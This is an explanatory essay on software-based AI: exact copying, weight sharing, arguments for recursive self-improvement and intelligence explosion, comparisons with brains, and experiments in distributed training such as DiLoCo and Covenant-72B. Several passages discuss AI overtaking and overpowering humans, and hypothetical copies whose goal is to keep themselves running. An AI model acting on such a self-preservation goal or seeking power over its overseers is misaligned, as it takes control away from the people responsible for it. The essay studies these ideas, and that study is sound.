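# Copyable, self-improving AI and the balance of power between humans and machines

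## What it means for a mind to be software

Present-day artificial intelligence is software. An AI model is a large file of numbers and a program that does arithmetic with them on mass-produced computer chips. Its owners can therefore copy it exactly, move it to a faster machine, install it in a robot, or alter it and keep the old version as a backup. Nobody can do any of this with a human brain. Since the middle of the twentieth century, some mathematicians and computer scientists have argued that because of this difference, machines could come to exceed humans in knowledge and physical ability, could do so quickly once AI began to improve AI, and could end up with more power than humans as a result. Other researchers doubt one or more of these claims.

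### Weights, copies and compute

The numbers in the file are the weights. A neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI, turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. In training, a computer runs the network on a huge number of examples, compares each output with the desired one, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the output. *Understanding AI*, a software developer's guide, likens the weights to knobs and describes a model that has a trillion of them but uses only 32 billion for any one fragment of text. Chatbots run on large language models, which learn from large collections of text, typically by predicting the next fragment, according to Harvard's Belfer Center.

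The maker of a phone translation app trains a network once, on many sentences paired with their translations, and stores the result as a file of weights. Every customer downloads the same file. When a traveller points the phone at a menu, the phone runs the model, which means it passes the words through the network and displays the result without changing the weights. A million travellers can do this at the same moment. Each running process is a copy, or instance, of the same model, and no copy had to learn French separately. The travellers would each have to learn it separately because, as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has stressed, what a brain has learned works only in that brain. Developers can also wrap the same weights in agent code, a program that supplies tools and instructions and lets the model act over many steps, so that it can book the restaurant as well as read the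 menu.

All of this takes computation, or "compute". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates three uses of compute in its models of AI progress. Training compute is used to produce a model, inference compute to run it, and experimental compute to test research ideas. For example, the app's maker might train twenty small networks to find out whether a new design translates better. Copying the weights costs very little, but a second copy needs its own chips to run alongside the first at full speed, and experiments also need chips that copying doesn't supply.

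Better methods can replace some of that hardware. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so it doubles when a new method trains an equally good translator with half the compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it rose by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or doubled roughly every nine months, by one simple measure: the training compute needed to match GPT-2 (a language model that OpenAI released in 2019) at predicting text. They add that a fuller measure would consider what models can do with their predictions and whether the gains depend on model size.

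In this argument, a mind is anything that does cognitive work, such as translating, planning or writing code, whether or not it is conscious. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, observed that Alan Turing had avoided the metaphysical question by defining "thinking" as the ability to answer questions over a teleprinter as a human would. The philosopher David Chalmers likewise measures intelligence by behaviour alone in *The Singularity* (2010), arguing that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world even if they had no inner life.

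### The argument in four steps

The case that software minds could overtake human ones, and then overpower them, rests on four claims:

1. People, or AI systems themselves, can copy an AI model exactly and move it from machine to machine.
2. This gives AI advantages over humans in knowledge, speed, numbers and bodies.
3. AI that does AI research improves its successors, possibly faster and faster.
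4. The gap in ability becomes a gap in power.

Copying and moving are ordinary engineering for both the translation app and the largest models, although the cost differs a good deal. The advantages in the second claim need more evidence. If one copy learns something, its owner could in principle pass the lesson to all the others. Faster chips could speed up every copy, more chips would allow more copies, and one set of weights could control many robots. But copying a mediocre translator doesn't make its translations better, so the value of these advantages depends on the task and on how well copies work together.

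The claim about self-improvement rests instead on the fact that much of the work of building AI consists of writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results, which a sufficiently able AI could also do. Power is the ability to get one's way when others resist, which is different from skill. A chess grandmaster plays far better than the tournament organiser but still has to follow the organiser's schedule. Someone could therefore accept the first three claims in full and reject the fourth.

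### Good's argument and where it came from

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked alongside Turing, made the classic statement of the self-improvement claim. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that later retellings often drop. Good correctly guessed that work toward such a machine would involve vast artificial neural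 circuitry. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

Chalmers explains why each machine in the sequence should be more intelligent than the last. A machine more intelligent than any human is better than any human at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than the best humans can design. Because humans designed the first machine, it is no better than the best humans can design, so it can design a machine more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each later machine. Chalmers states the argument as three premises: there will be human-level AI within centuries; within decades of that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and within decades of that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", meaning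 anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to build others, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention.

Good's argument is neat, but it establishes less than he thought. It concludes that each machine will be better than its designer, but not by how much. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the next gain is 5 per cent, the one after that 2.5 per cent, and the gains keep halving. Every machine is better than its designer, yet none is ever much more than a fifth more intelligent than the first. Cunningham and colleagues similarly dispute Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, since it need not if each new idea is harder to find than the last. J. S. Hall noticed a more basic gap. If humans can build a machine that is their equal, that machine can presumably build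 another equal, but it doesn't logically follow that either can keep improving without limit. Chalmers acknowledges that he is simplifying when he assumes that a single measure of intelligence can rank all these systems, and anyone who denies this will reject his definitions.

Others had similar ideas before Good, and *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, 2012) collects the early statements. In lectures in 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann described a critical level of complexity below which machines can build only machines simpler than themselves, and above which the process "can become explosive". Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Good had published a version of the explosion argument by 1959, in which he already said that the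 important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

Copying entered the story with Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the theory of machine learning. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, pointed out that training the first very intelligent machine would be expensive and training the next very cheap, since people could transfer the contents of its memory. He imagined ten thousand duplicates of a machine with human problem-solving ability, enough by his reckoning to match the world's computer scientists, and wrote two equations for what would happen next. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and R the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

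dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

Money buys researchers, who make computing cheaper, so the same money then buys more researchers. Solomonoff chose the constant A so that the human community alone would double the value of x every four years. Combined, the equations make the growth of c depend on the square of c, and for any positive level of spending c reaches infinity at a definite date. If R is 1, which is enough to buy a second community in a year at the starting price, that date is less than five years away. At a tenth of that spending, it is about eleven years away. Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally. He remarked that such results usually mean the equations have broken down, in this case because computing costs might not keep falling exponentially, and he instead expected growth by a factor of at least 100 in the eleven years.

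The idea reached a wider public through the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, expected each generation of machines to produce the next "on a still-shorter time scale". He thought Good had seen the runaway clearly but avoided its consequence, which was that such a machine would be no more a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, argued that AI might pass the human level quickly because it could improve itself, because people could add hardware, and because transistors switch faster than neurons. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, made recursive self-improvement central to his argument. An AI that gets smarter also gets better at writing AI, so it can rewrite itself again more effectively.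 Cunningham and colleagues credit him with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement" and perhaps with coining it.

### Help, automation, acceleration, explosion

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system's improvements also make it, or its successor, better at producing further improvements. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, likewise distinguish the capacity to improve from performance on a task. A chess program that trains on its own games gets better at chess but not at designing chess programs.

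Yudkowsky originally pictured a "seed AI", a single program that, as LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines it, keeps rewriting its own source code with no human involved. In current practice, however, training produces the weights, so a substantially better model is usually a new model, and companies use their existing models to help staff build the next one. The critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reasonably asks what the "self" is. It might be a set of weights, the agent code around them, or a whole laboratory with its people and chips, and a claim of self-improvement that is plausible for the laboratory can be quite implausible for the weights.

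Cunningham and colleagues found that writers also disagree about how broadly to apply the term "RSI" (recursive self-improvement). Some use it for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes most technologies since the dawn of humanity, while others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated the process. Cunningham and colleagues prefer to define several narrower terms. A hypothetical example shows how much these terms differ. A laboratory has a fixed staff and a fixed stock of chips, and its algorithmic efficiency doubles every twelve months.

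Suppose first that the staff get an AI coding assistant, and the doubling time drops to nine months and stays there. AI is now helping with AI research, but the speedup happens only once.

Next, suppose AI can do everything the researchers did, equally well and at the same cost. Cunningham and colleagues call this "R&D automatability" rather than "automation" because the laboratory might still employ humans out of habit or because a regulator insists. If the laboratory does hand over all the work, the research is fully automated. Full automation does not determine the pace of progress from then on. For example, the doubling time might fall to three months, then lengthen to six and later to twelve as the easier ideas ran out.

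Self-sustaining acceleration means that doubling times keep shrinking, say from twelve months to ten and then to eight, even though nobody adds people or chips. This happens if a 1 per cent rise in efficiency increases the flow of new improvements by more than 1 per cent, counting the help that better models give. Full automation does not guarantee that this condition is met, and in these models a laboratory with humans still working in it could meet it. By the paper's rough calculation, the feedback is currently below this threshold but getting stronger. Acceleration can also stop, because the strength of the feedback may change as the technology advances. For example, a laboratory might speed up for three years and then run short of data.

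An intelligence explosion, in the strict sense that these economists use, is growth that becomes infinite in finite time. If the first doubling takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. As Chalmers says, physics rules this out, though he thinks human thought is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits. Most people use the phrase more loosely to mean very fast growth in AI ability, driven by AI research that AI does. Good wrote that automation would "unquestionably" lead to an explosion, and most of the present dispute is about the steps between the two.

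### Copying without self-improvement, and the reverse

The advantages of being software and the feedback from AI research could each exist without the other, though people often discuss them together. If all AI research stopped tomorrow, anyone holding the weights of a capable model could still run a million copies of it, move them to faster chips as chipmakers produced them, and put them to work in offices or in robots. The effect on the people who now do that work might still be very large, even though no model would be better than today's.

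By contrast, nobody could copy a machine whose knowledge was inseparable from its hardware, as a brain's is, but such a machine could still design a better one. Good does not mention copying in his argument, which would hold even for a single irreplaceable device that thought at human speed.

Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which faster machines design still faster machines, and calls the two logically independent. Vinge imagines a dog's mind running at very high speed, which might live through a thousand years of dog life without reaching a single human insight. Running a mind faster does not necessarily improve its thinking, and by the same reasoning, neither does making more copies of it.

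Copying and self-improvement would reinforce each other if both occurred. In Chalmers's example, a machine needs two years of its own time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. By an outside clock, the first generation takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the whole infinite series fits into four years. Copies would contribute more simply, by supplying researchers, as Solomonoff saw. Salvaggio's main objection is to this link between copying and improvement. He points out that today's AI agents are many instances of the same training, whereas recursive improvement needs variety in its inputs, and a crowd of near-identical researchers may converge on the same few ideas. If he is right, copying does much less for AI research than the number of copies would suggest, though it would still serve the million travellers reading their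 menus just as well.

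## Reasoning from first principles: software minds compared with brains

People argued for the advantages of software minds long before anyone had a capable model to experiment on. They compared what computers and brains are made of and what each could do in principle. Three lists cover most of these advantages. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives ten, which AI Impacts reproduces in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) uses four categories: better hardware, self-improvement, co-operation, and freedom from human handicaps such as biased reasoning. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists six.

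| Advantage | Bostrom | Sotala | Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Faster elements and faster internal signals | Serial and parallel power | Internal processing speed |
| Input and output | Extra sensors, in passing | Faster communication between minds | Own entry |
| Memory | Storage capacity | Follows from parallel power | Working memory and memorisation |
| Exact copying | Duplicability | Copyability | Lossless replication, memories included |
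| Backup | Not listed | Rested "snapshots" of a worker | Part of lossless replication |
| Editing | Editability, new mental modules | A whole category | Not in the list |
| Sharing experience | Swapping data files | Transfer of skills | Shared data and shared weight updates |
| Common goals | Goal coordination | Perfect co-operation | Not in the list |
| Change of hardware | Scalable, reconfigurable hardware | Upgrades | Substrate independence |

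The lists differ partly because their authors had different machines in mind. Bostrom and Sotala include "uploads", hypothetical copies of human brains that run as software. Genewein and colleagues write about AI alone, list only the advantages that grow with more compute, and discuss self-improvement separately. Sotala's category of human handicaps has held up least well. He supposed that a designed AI might never have human biases, but a language model learns from human writing and can pick up human mistakes along with the knowledge. His point about boredom and fatigue is stronger, because designers don't have to build either into a machine.

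### Speed, bandwidth and memory

A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, a difference of seven orders of magnitude by Bostrom's count. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while optical links carry them at up to 300 million metres a second. For any two parts of a brain to exchange a message and a reply within a hundredth of a second, the brain can be no more than about 60 centimetres across. A computer under the same constraint could be the size of a dwarf planet. The forum post *Digital brains beat biological ones because diffusion is too slow* attributes some of the delay in brains to chemistry, since a signal typically takes up to a millisecond to pass between two neurons while molecules drift across the gap.

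Brains make up for slow neurons by using billions of them at once. Bostrom estimates that anything a brain does in under a second takes at most about a hundred steps in sequence. Computers are therefore much better suited to tasks in which each of a million steps depends on the one before.

The factor of ten million does not carry over to thinking, however. A chip needs many ticks to run a model once, and one reply to *Digital brains beat biological ones because diffusion is too slow* points out that it must also keep fetching the model's weights from memory. On the podcast *Machine Learning*, Geoffrey Hinton puts the speed advantage of computers over brains in the thousands. Adding chips may not help much either. Sotala cites Amdahl's law: if a fraction f of a job can run in parallel, n processors speed it up by a factor of

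1 / ((1 − f) + f/n).

If 90 per cent of a job can run in parallel, a thousand processors make it only 9.9 times as fast, and no number of processors will make it ten times as fast. The extra processors may still be useful, because people often use them to take on a bigger problem rather than finish the same one sooner. Even a modest gain in speed adds up, since a mind that ran 10 per cent faster than its rivals would gain more than a month on them every year.

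Software can also take in information faster than people can. Genewein and colleagues note that today's language models can read several books in seconds. People can hold four or five items in mind at once, though Bostrom warns against comparing human working memory directly with a computer's. He cites one estimate that an adult's long-term memory holds about a billion bits, less than a cheap smartphone stores. In a television interview that Digital Scholarship quotes, Hinton said that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and a human brain about 100 trillion, yet the chatbot knew far more. He inferred that chatbots have a much better way of getting knowledge into their connections. But his comparison counts the kind of knowledge that people write down. A brain's connections also hold the skills needed to walk over rough ground or recognise a cousin by her voice, and a chatbot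 has learned little of that.

### Copies, backups and new hardware

Digital information survives copying because it comes in discrete states. A chip treats any voltage near the high level as a 1 and any voltage near the low level as a 0, then passes on a clean value, so small disturbances disappear instead of building up. An analog device works with continuous quantities, so any disturbance changes the result. *Neural Computation Runs on Dissipative Structures Under Cyclic Calibration* (2026) groups brains with analog devices and argues that a brain's activity uses up and alters the tissue that carries it, which would mean that there is no separate program to extract.

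Genewein and colleagues stress that a copy of a model can include its memories as well as its code. An AI translator that had spent a month on one client's contracts could become twenty translators that all remembered the contracts. A human child starts out helpless and has none of its parents' memories. Sotala points out that a child needs nine months of gestation and two or three decades before it can do productive work, whereas a digital copy can start as soon as there is hardware to run it.

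In the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton calls digital minds immortal because a backup of their connection strengths lets them survive the destruction of their hardware. Owners can also halt a program and resume it years later, which Genewein and colleagues suggest would suit long space journeys. Sotala describes saving an uploaded worker while it is rested, then deleting the tired version and starting again from the saved one. Restoring a backup loses whatever the mind has learned since, so the restarted worker would not remember the work the deleted version had done.

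A model's code does not depend on a particular machine, so its owner can also move it to a faster computer or one that uses less energy. A person can use a faster computer too, but cannot move their mind to a different brain.

### Editing without understanding

Bostrom argues that people can experiment with software far more easily than with living tissue. Sotala imagines a digital mind making thousands or even millions of altered copies of itself, testing them at length and deleting any that the change had harmed, which no surgeon could do with patients.

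It is easy to change a neural network's weight by an exact amount but hard to know which weight to change. In Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), Hinton recalls displaying all the weights of a small network on an early workstation, where one mouse button made a weight slightly smaller and another made it slightly bigger. He found editing the network this way "really difficult", and training it worked far better. His explanation of why a network's answers rarely have simple explanations suggests one reason. He imagines a network that answers "yes" because 600,000 weak patterns in the data favour yes and 300,000 favour no. No small set of weights in such a network would hold the answer, so there would be no obvious place to make a correction. Hinton says that someone who wanted a more empathetic model should train it on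 examples of empathy.

The value of being able to edit a software mind depends on how intelligible minds turn out to be. Sotala asks whether general intelligence follows from a compact theory, like relativity, or is a collection of many separate tricks. If it is a collection of tricks, improving a mind could be slow. Trial and error on copies would still work without a theory, but every trial uses compute, and the harm from some changes might appear only long after the test.

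### Mortal and immortal computation

Hinton argues that the most important advantage of digital minds is that exactly the same model can run on physically different machines. As he explains in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, this is possible because every chip of a given design behaves in the same way. Engineers designed digital computers like this so that a person could tell them exactly what to do, but it requires precise manufacturing and a lot of energy.

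A computer that learns what to do may not need this guarantee. An analog device can store each weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny component. The current through the component equals the voltage times the conductance, so the device multiplies using very little energy, and currents that meet in a wire add together. No two such devices are quite alike. Some components, for example, conduct slightly more than they should. Learning can work around these quirks and even exploit them, but the resulting weights suit only that device and give wrong answers on another. Hinton calls this mortal computation, because the knowledge dies with the hardware, as it does in a brain.

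A mortal computer can still pass on some of its knowledge through distillation, in which a new device learns to imitate the old one's outputs. Human education is similar, and Hinton calls it slow and painful. Analog hardware is also harder to train. Backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how each weight should change, needs an accurate description of the computation, which is hard to get for a device with unknown quirks. Nobody has yet found an analog procedure that scales nearly as well.

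Digital copies can share what they learn directly. Suppose n copies start with the same weights, w, and each reads a different batch of text of the same size. Copy number i calculates a gradient, gᵢ, which is a list showing how much its error would change if each weight rose slightly. The copies average their lists and all make the same update:

new w = w − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)/n,

where η sets the size of the step. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the copies end up exactly where one network would be if it had read all n batches before taking that step. They are still identical, and can do it again.

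Hinton reached this conclusion while trying to make machines more like brains. According to the Digital Watch transcript, he was working on how analog computers could run large language models on 30 watts instead of megawatts. For fifty years he had thought that AI would improve as it became more brain-like, but at the beginning of 2023 he decided that digital computation had something "the brain can never have". A thousand copies of a digital model can learn from a thousand streams of experience and share everything they learn, whereas a person has one lifetime of experience plus whatever other people manage to put into words. He thinks this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

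He expects the advantage to grow as AI agents begin to act in the world. A computer can run a collection of images through one network very quickly, but nobody can speed up a negotiation with another person or a night's sleep in a medical study. AI agents can gain such experience sooner by having many copies gain it at the same time.

Some writers question how sharp the distinction is, or which side of it AI should be on. In *Hinton*, the pseudonymous forum writer the gears to ascension (2023) suggests scanning a trained analog chip, transferring approximate values to another chip and then using distillation to correct the errors. The copy would be inexact but perhaps good enough. This is conjecture, though it is more plausible for a manufactured chip than for a brain. *Mortal Computation* (2023) accepts the distinction but argues that artificial general intelligence may need mortal computation,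 and presents its advantages as especially relevant in a time of climate change. If that is right, the most capable AI might lose some of the copying and sharing that impressed Hinton.

### Ten billion to one

On *Machine Learning*, Hinton compares the two ways of sharing. A sentence carries perhaps 100 bits of information. Copies with a trillion weights exchange about a trillion bits each time they share a gradient. The ratio is

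10¹² / 10² = 10¹⁰,

or ten billion to one.

The inputs are reasonable. In *Mind and Machine Intelligence*, the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence uses Claude Shannon's estimate that an English word carries 12 bits on average, so 100 bits is a sentence of about eight words. A trillion bits allows only one bit for each weight, which is low if anything. The ratio is the same if we compare speeds. A connection that carries 100 billion bits a second moves a trillion bits in ten seconds, and at Hinton's optimistic figure of ten bits a second, a speaker conveys 100 bits in that time.

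However, copies learn much less from a shared gradient than its size suggests. Suppose one copy reads a million words, which contain about 12 million bits by Shannon's estimate, and calculates a gradient from them. The other copies have the same weights, so they could have calculated the same gradient from the text. It therefore can't give them more than 12 million bits of new information, even if it takes a trillion bits to send. Receiving it does save them the work of reading the text, which is valuable. Counting 12 million bits instead of a trillion reduces each contributing copy's advantage over one sentence from a factor of ten billion to 120,000. That is still very large, but it would shrink further if the text mostly repeated what the network already knew.

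Human sentences can also have a larger effect than their length in bits suggests. "The bridge is closed" carries about 48 bits, but a driver who hears it may replan her whole day because she already knows the roads and where she has to be. People also communicate through longer texts, and a 100,000-word textbook offers every reader more than a million bits, although each has to take them in at human speed.

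Averaging also works only if corresponding units do the same job in each copy. Suppose two small networks each have two internal units. In one, the first unit detects French and the second detects German, while in the other the jobs are swapped. Both networks work, but averaging their weights makes each unit half a French detector and half a German detector, so neither does its job. Bostrom said that memory sharing similarly needs a standard format, and Genewein and colleagues restrict the direct sharing of weight updates to homogeneous copies. Models from different companies generally have to teach each other through text or distillation, much as people do, though far faster. Copies of one model also drift apart if each learns separately for long enough, and only experiments can show how far they can drift before averaging fails.

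Genewein and colleagues add that watching someone else's experience may not be enough to learn how to make decisions. For example, a recording of another copy's negotiation shows how the other side responded to that copy's offers, but not how the other side would have responded to a different offer.

### What a brain gains from its limits

The clearest disadvantage of digital minds is their energy use. Hinton compared 30 watts for a brain with megawatts for digital systems, and one megawatt could power more than 33,000 brains. That overstates the difference, because a data centre can train a model that millions of people will use, or answer many of them at once. Genewein and colleagues agree that analog computation could in principle be more efficient, and that digital systems have to convert signals when they interact with the physical world. Expensive energy limits how large a model its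 owners can afford and how many copies they can run, but it doesn't stop the copies from sharing what they learn.

Lawrence's objection is more fundamental, because he treats a supposed human handicap as a source of human intelligence. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, introduced "embodiment factors", which compare how much an entity can compute with how much it can communicate. His lecture notes, *Narratives in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, illustrate this with Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor who could move only one eye after a stroke. Bauby wrote a book at two minutes a word, or six bits a minute. An ordinary speaker manages about 2,000 bits a minute, and a computer manages billions. Lawrence credits a human brain with a billion billion calculations a second, which works out at about 3 × 10¹⁶ for every bit spoken. His computer makes a few thousand per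 bit at most, so even ordinary speakers communicate very little relative to what they compute.

Humans can communicate so little information at a time that they have to choose carefully what to say. In *The New World*, Lawrence describes how people who work closely together model each other's intentions, so they need to communicate only when someone departs from the model. Genewein and colleagues summarise the objection that this communication bottleneck forces humans to form deep models of the world and of other agents, with a hierarchy of abstractions. A machine that can send and receive raw data in bulk may not need such abstractions and may never learn to form them.

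This may well explain something about human minds, but it is weaker as a prediction about machines. Limited storage can reward abstraction just as limited communication does. A network must predict far more text than its weights could memorise, so it does better if it finds general rules. Genewein and colleagues accordingly describe large-scale training as an approximation to compression. They also observe that models trained on human data seem able to reason with human abstractions to some degree, though they leave open whether this is enough. They mention an AI-generated, computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem about quantum speed-ups, and it is difficult to see how a system with only shallow abstractions could have produced it. Lawrence could still be right that machines will form abstractions very different from human ones.

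### Common goals and common mistakes

Large groups of people often fail to act in their common interest. Sotala draws on Mancur Olson's explanation that each member's contribution makes a negligible difference, so each has a reason to let the others do the work. Copies of one program could avoid this problem if they all shared one goal. Bostrom calls such a group a "copy clan". Its members would not need to police each other, and one might accept deletion if the others could carry on.

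Identical code does not guarantee identical goals, though. If a program's goal is to keep itself running, two copies competing for one chip have conflicting goals. Their goals match only if they concern something outside the copies, such as finishing a client's contract. Sotala acknowledges that uploads might not co-operate with each other any better than people do today.

Copies also share weaknesses. Suppose five advisers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote will be right 94 per cent of the time. If the advisers are identical copies that always give the same answer, the vote will be right only 80 per cent of the time. Real copies would usually fall in between, because different instructions or randomness in their outputs would occasionally make them disagree. Still, a misleading document that fools one copy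 is likely to fool many. Human organisations suffer from groupthink too, but their members at least had different upbringings. Copies that match more closely can combine what they learn more easily but are less able to correct one another, a trade-off that the lists of advantages omit.

### Limits on any intelligence

Even a superintelligence would face limits. Genewein and colleagues begin with the physical ones: no signal can travel faster than light, erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, and a finite space with finite energy can hold only so much information. These limits are a long way off. Sotala cites an estimate that a one-kilogram computer made of ordinary matter could in principle perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second. The upper end of the same paper's range for running an uploaded brain in real time is 10²⁵, fifteen orders of magnitude lower.

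Other limits are much closer. Experiments on living things, economies and the weather often have to run in real time, because nobody can simulate these systems accurately enough. Ten thousand copies of a plant scientist could design ten thousand field trials overnight, but the wheat would still need a season to grow. Building things takes time and materials. The finite precision of measurements also limits how well any mind can predict or control a complicated system.

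Mathematics also imposes limits. Some problems become harder so quickly that more computing power barely helps. If each extra item doubles the work, a computer a million times faster can handle only about twenty more items in the same time. No program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever stop running. Genewein and colleagues point out that limits on computing time often apply only to the worst case, and that approximate solutions can work well in practice. They also concede that we can't tell from any of these limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the climate. The same limits apply to humans, so they narrow the gap only where people are already close to the best possible performance, as in noughts and crosses, where no superintelligence could beat a careful child.

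Arguments of this kind can show that something is possible. Brains are far from the physical limits on computation, and machines can learn by copying and averaging weights, which brains cannot do. Genewein and colleagues reasonably conclude that AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AI systems. These arguments don't settle how large the advantage would be. In the University of Bristol abstract, Hinton calls digital minds "millions of times" more efficient than people at sharing information, while on *Machine Learning* the figure in the same argument is billions. Sotala left the size open because it depends on how fast hardware improves and how easily people or machines can modify minds.

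First principles are no better as a guide to timing. In 2016 Hinton predicted that AI would be much better than clinicians at interpreting medical images by 2021. In the 2024 Digital Watch interview he admitted he had been wrong, partly because medicine is slow to adopt new things and partly because he had overestimated short-term progress. He then predicted it would take another five to ten years.

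## Experiments on copies that share what they learn and work together

Hinton's case for digital minds rests on an ideal arrangement in which copies average their gradients after every step. This requires a very fast connection, which copies in distant data centres or different customers' offices don't have. Experiments since 2017 have measured how much of the benefit remains when copies share less often. More recent experiments have tested whether copies also work well together, and their results are much less favourable.

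### Averaging after a separation

In a hypothetical example, two copies of a model with three weights start from the same values. Copy A trains on French text for a hundred steps while copy B trains on German text, with no contact between them. Their owner then averages the weights.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both copies at the start | 0.50 | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| Copy A after French | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
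| Copy B after German | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Training on French changed copy A's weights by (+0.20, 0, −0.10), and training on German changed copy B's by (0, +0.40, +0.10), so the average change is (+0.10, +0.20, 0). Both copies apply this average and return to their separate texts. Each now has some of what the other learned, but only at half strength, and the two changes to the third weight have cancelled out.

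The outcome also differs from what one network would have learned by training on all the data. After its first step, copy A calculates each gradient from weights that differ from copy B's, and the longer the copies go without averaging, the further apart they drift. Averaging after every step amounts to ordinary training, as *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes.

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2017), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, called this procedure federated averaging. They wanted to train a shared model on data that stayed on people's phones, so each phone trained its own copy and sent back only the new weights. In their tests, federated averaging needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than averaging after every step.

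Researchers at Google DeepMind adapted the idea to language models in 2023 and called the result DiLoCo, for "distributed low-communication". Copies could take up to 500 steps between averages with only a small loss of quality, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). DiLoCo treats the average change as a direction and then chooses how far to move in it:

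new weights = old weights + s × (average change).

With s = 1 this is plain averaging. With s = 2 the toy model would end up at (0.70, 0.20, 1.00), which restores both lessons at full strength except where they conflicted. DiLoCo also uses momentum, which carries over some of the previous round's movement, so changes that recur across rounds build up. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that this step produces much better models than plain averaging does.

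### Training across distant machines

The original DiLoCo made every copy wait for the slowest one. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team removed the wait by letting each copy train at its own pace and send pieces of its weights to a central program, which averages whatever has arrived. Eight copies trained this way matched ordinary training for models of 2, 5 and 9 billion weights. In a longer run with 5 billion weights and a trillion tokens (fragments of text or images), they averaged 69.8 per cent on text tests and 58.8 per cent on image tests. Ordinary training averaged 70.1 and 58.7 per cent, and differences of that size are probably noise.

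Copies could also join partway through. The team started one run with four copies and added up to twelve more whenever simulated spare chips became available. The run finished in 62 per cent of the usual time, with no clear loss of accuracy. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a post about the same project, describes a 12-billion-weight model that the team trained across four US regions, over the kind of connections that already link data centres.

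In the most ambitious test, described in *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens, using unvetted volunteers connected by ordinary internet links. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, counts about 20 participants, each with eight high-end chips. Each participant took 30 training steps alone, then sent only the 64 largest changes out of every block of 4,096, rounded to two bits each. This made the messages more than 146 times smaller. Participants saved the rest and added them to later updates.

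Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 65.6 per cent for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6 per cent and LLaMA-2-70B scored 84.3. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled, because the models trained on different data. LLaMA 2 also dates from 2023, so the result shows that copies can learn together over the internet, but not that they can match a leading laboratory. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest internet runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest runs of any kind. Covenant-72B used roughly 5 × 10²³ operations (six per weight per token), which is within Epoch's range for those earlier internet runs. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* has since described distributed training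 at the scale of a hundred billion weights.

It is not yet known how the loss of quality grows with the number of copies. Epoch AI reports that going from one machine to eight was equivalent to dividing the training compute by 1.5. If each further eightfold increase reduces effective compute by the same factor, 10,000 machines would need about six times the compute of a centralised run. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team found that the method compares better with ordinary training as models get larger, so six may be an overestimate, but nobody has tried close to 10,000 machines.

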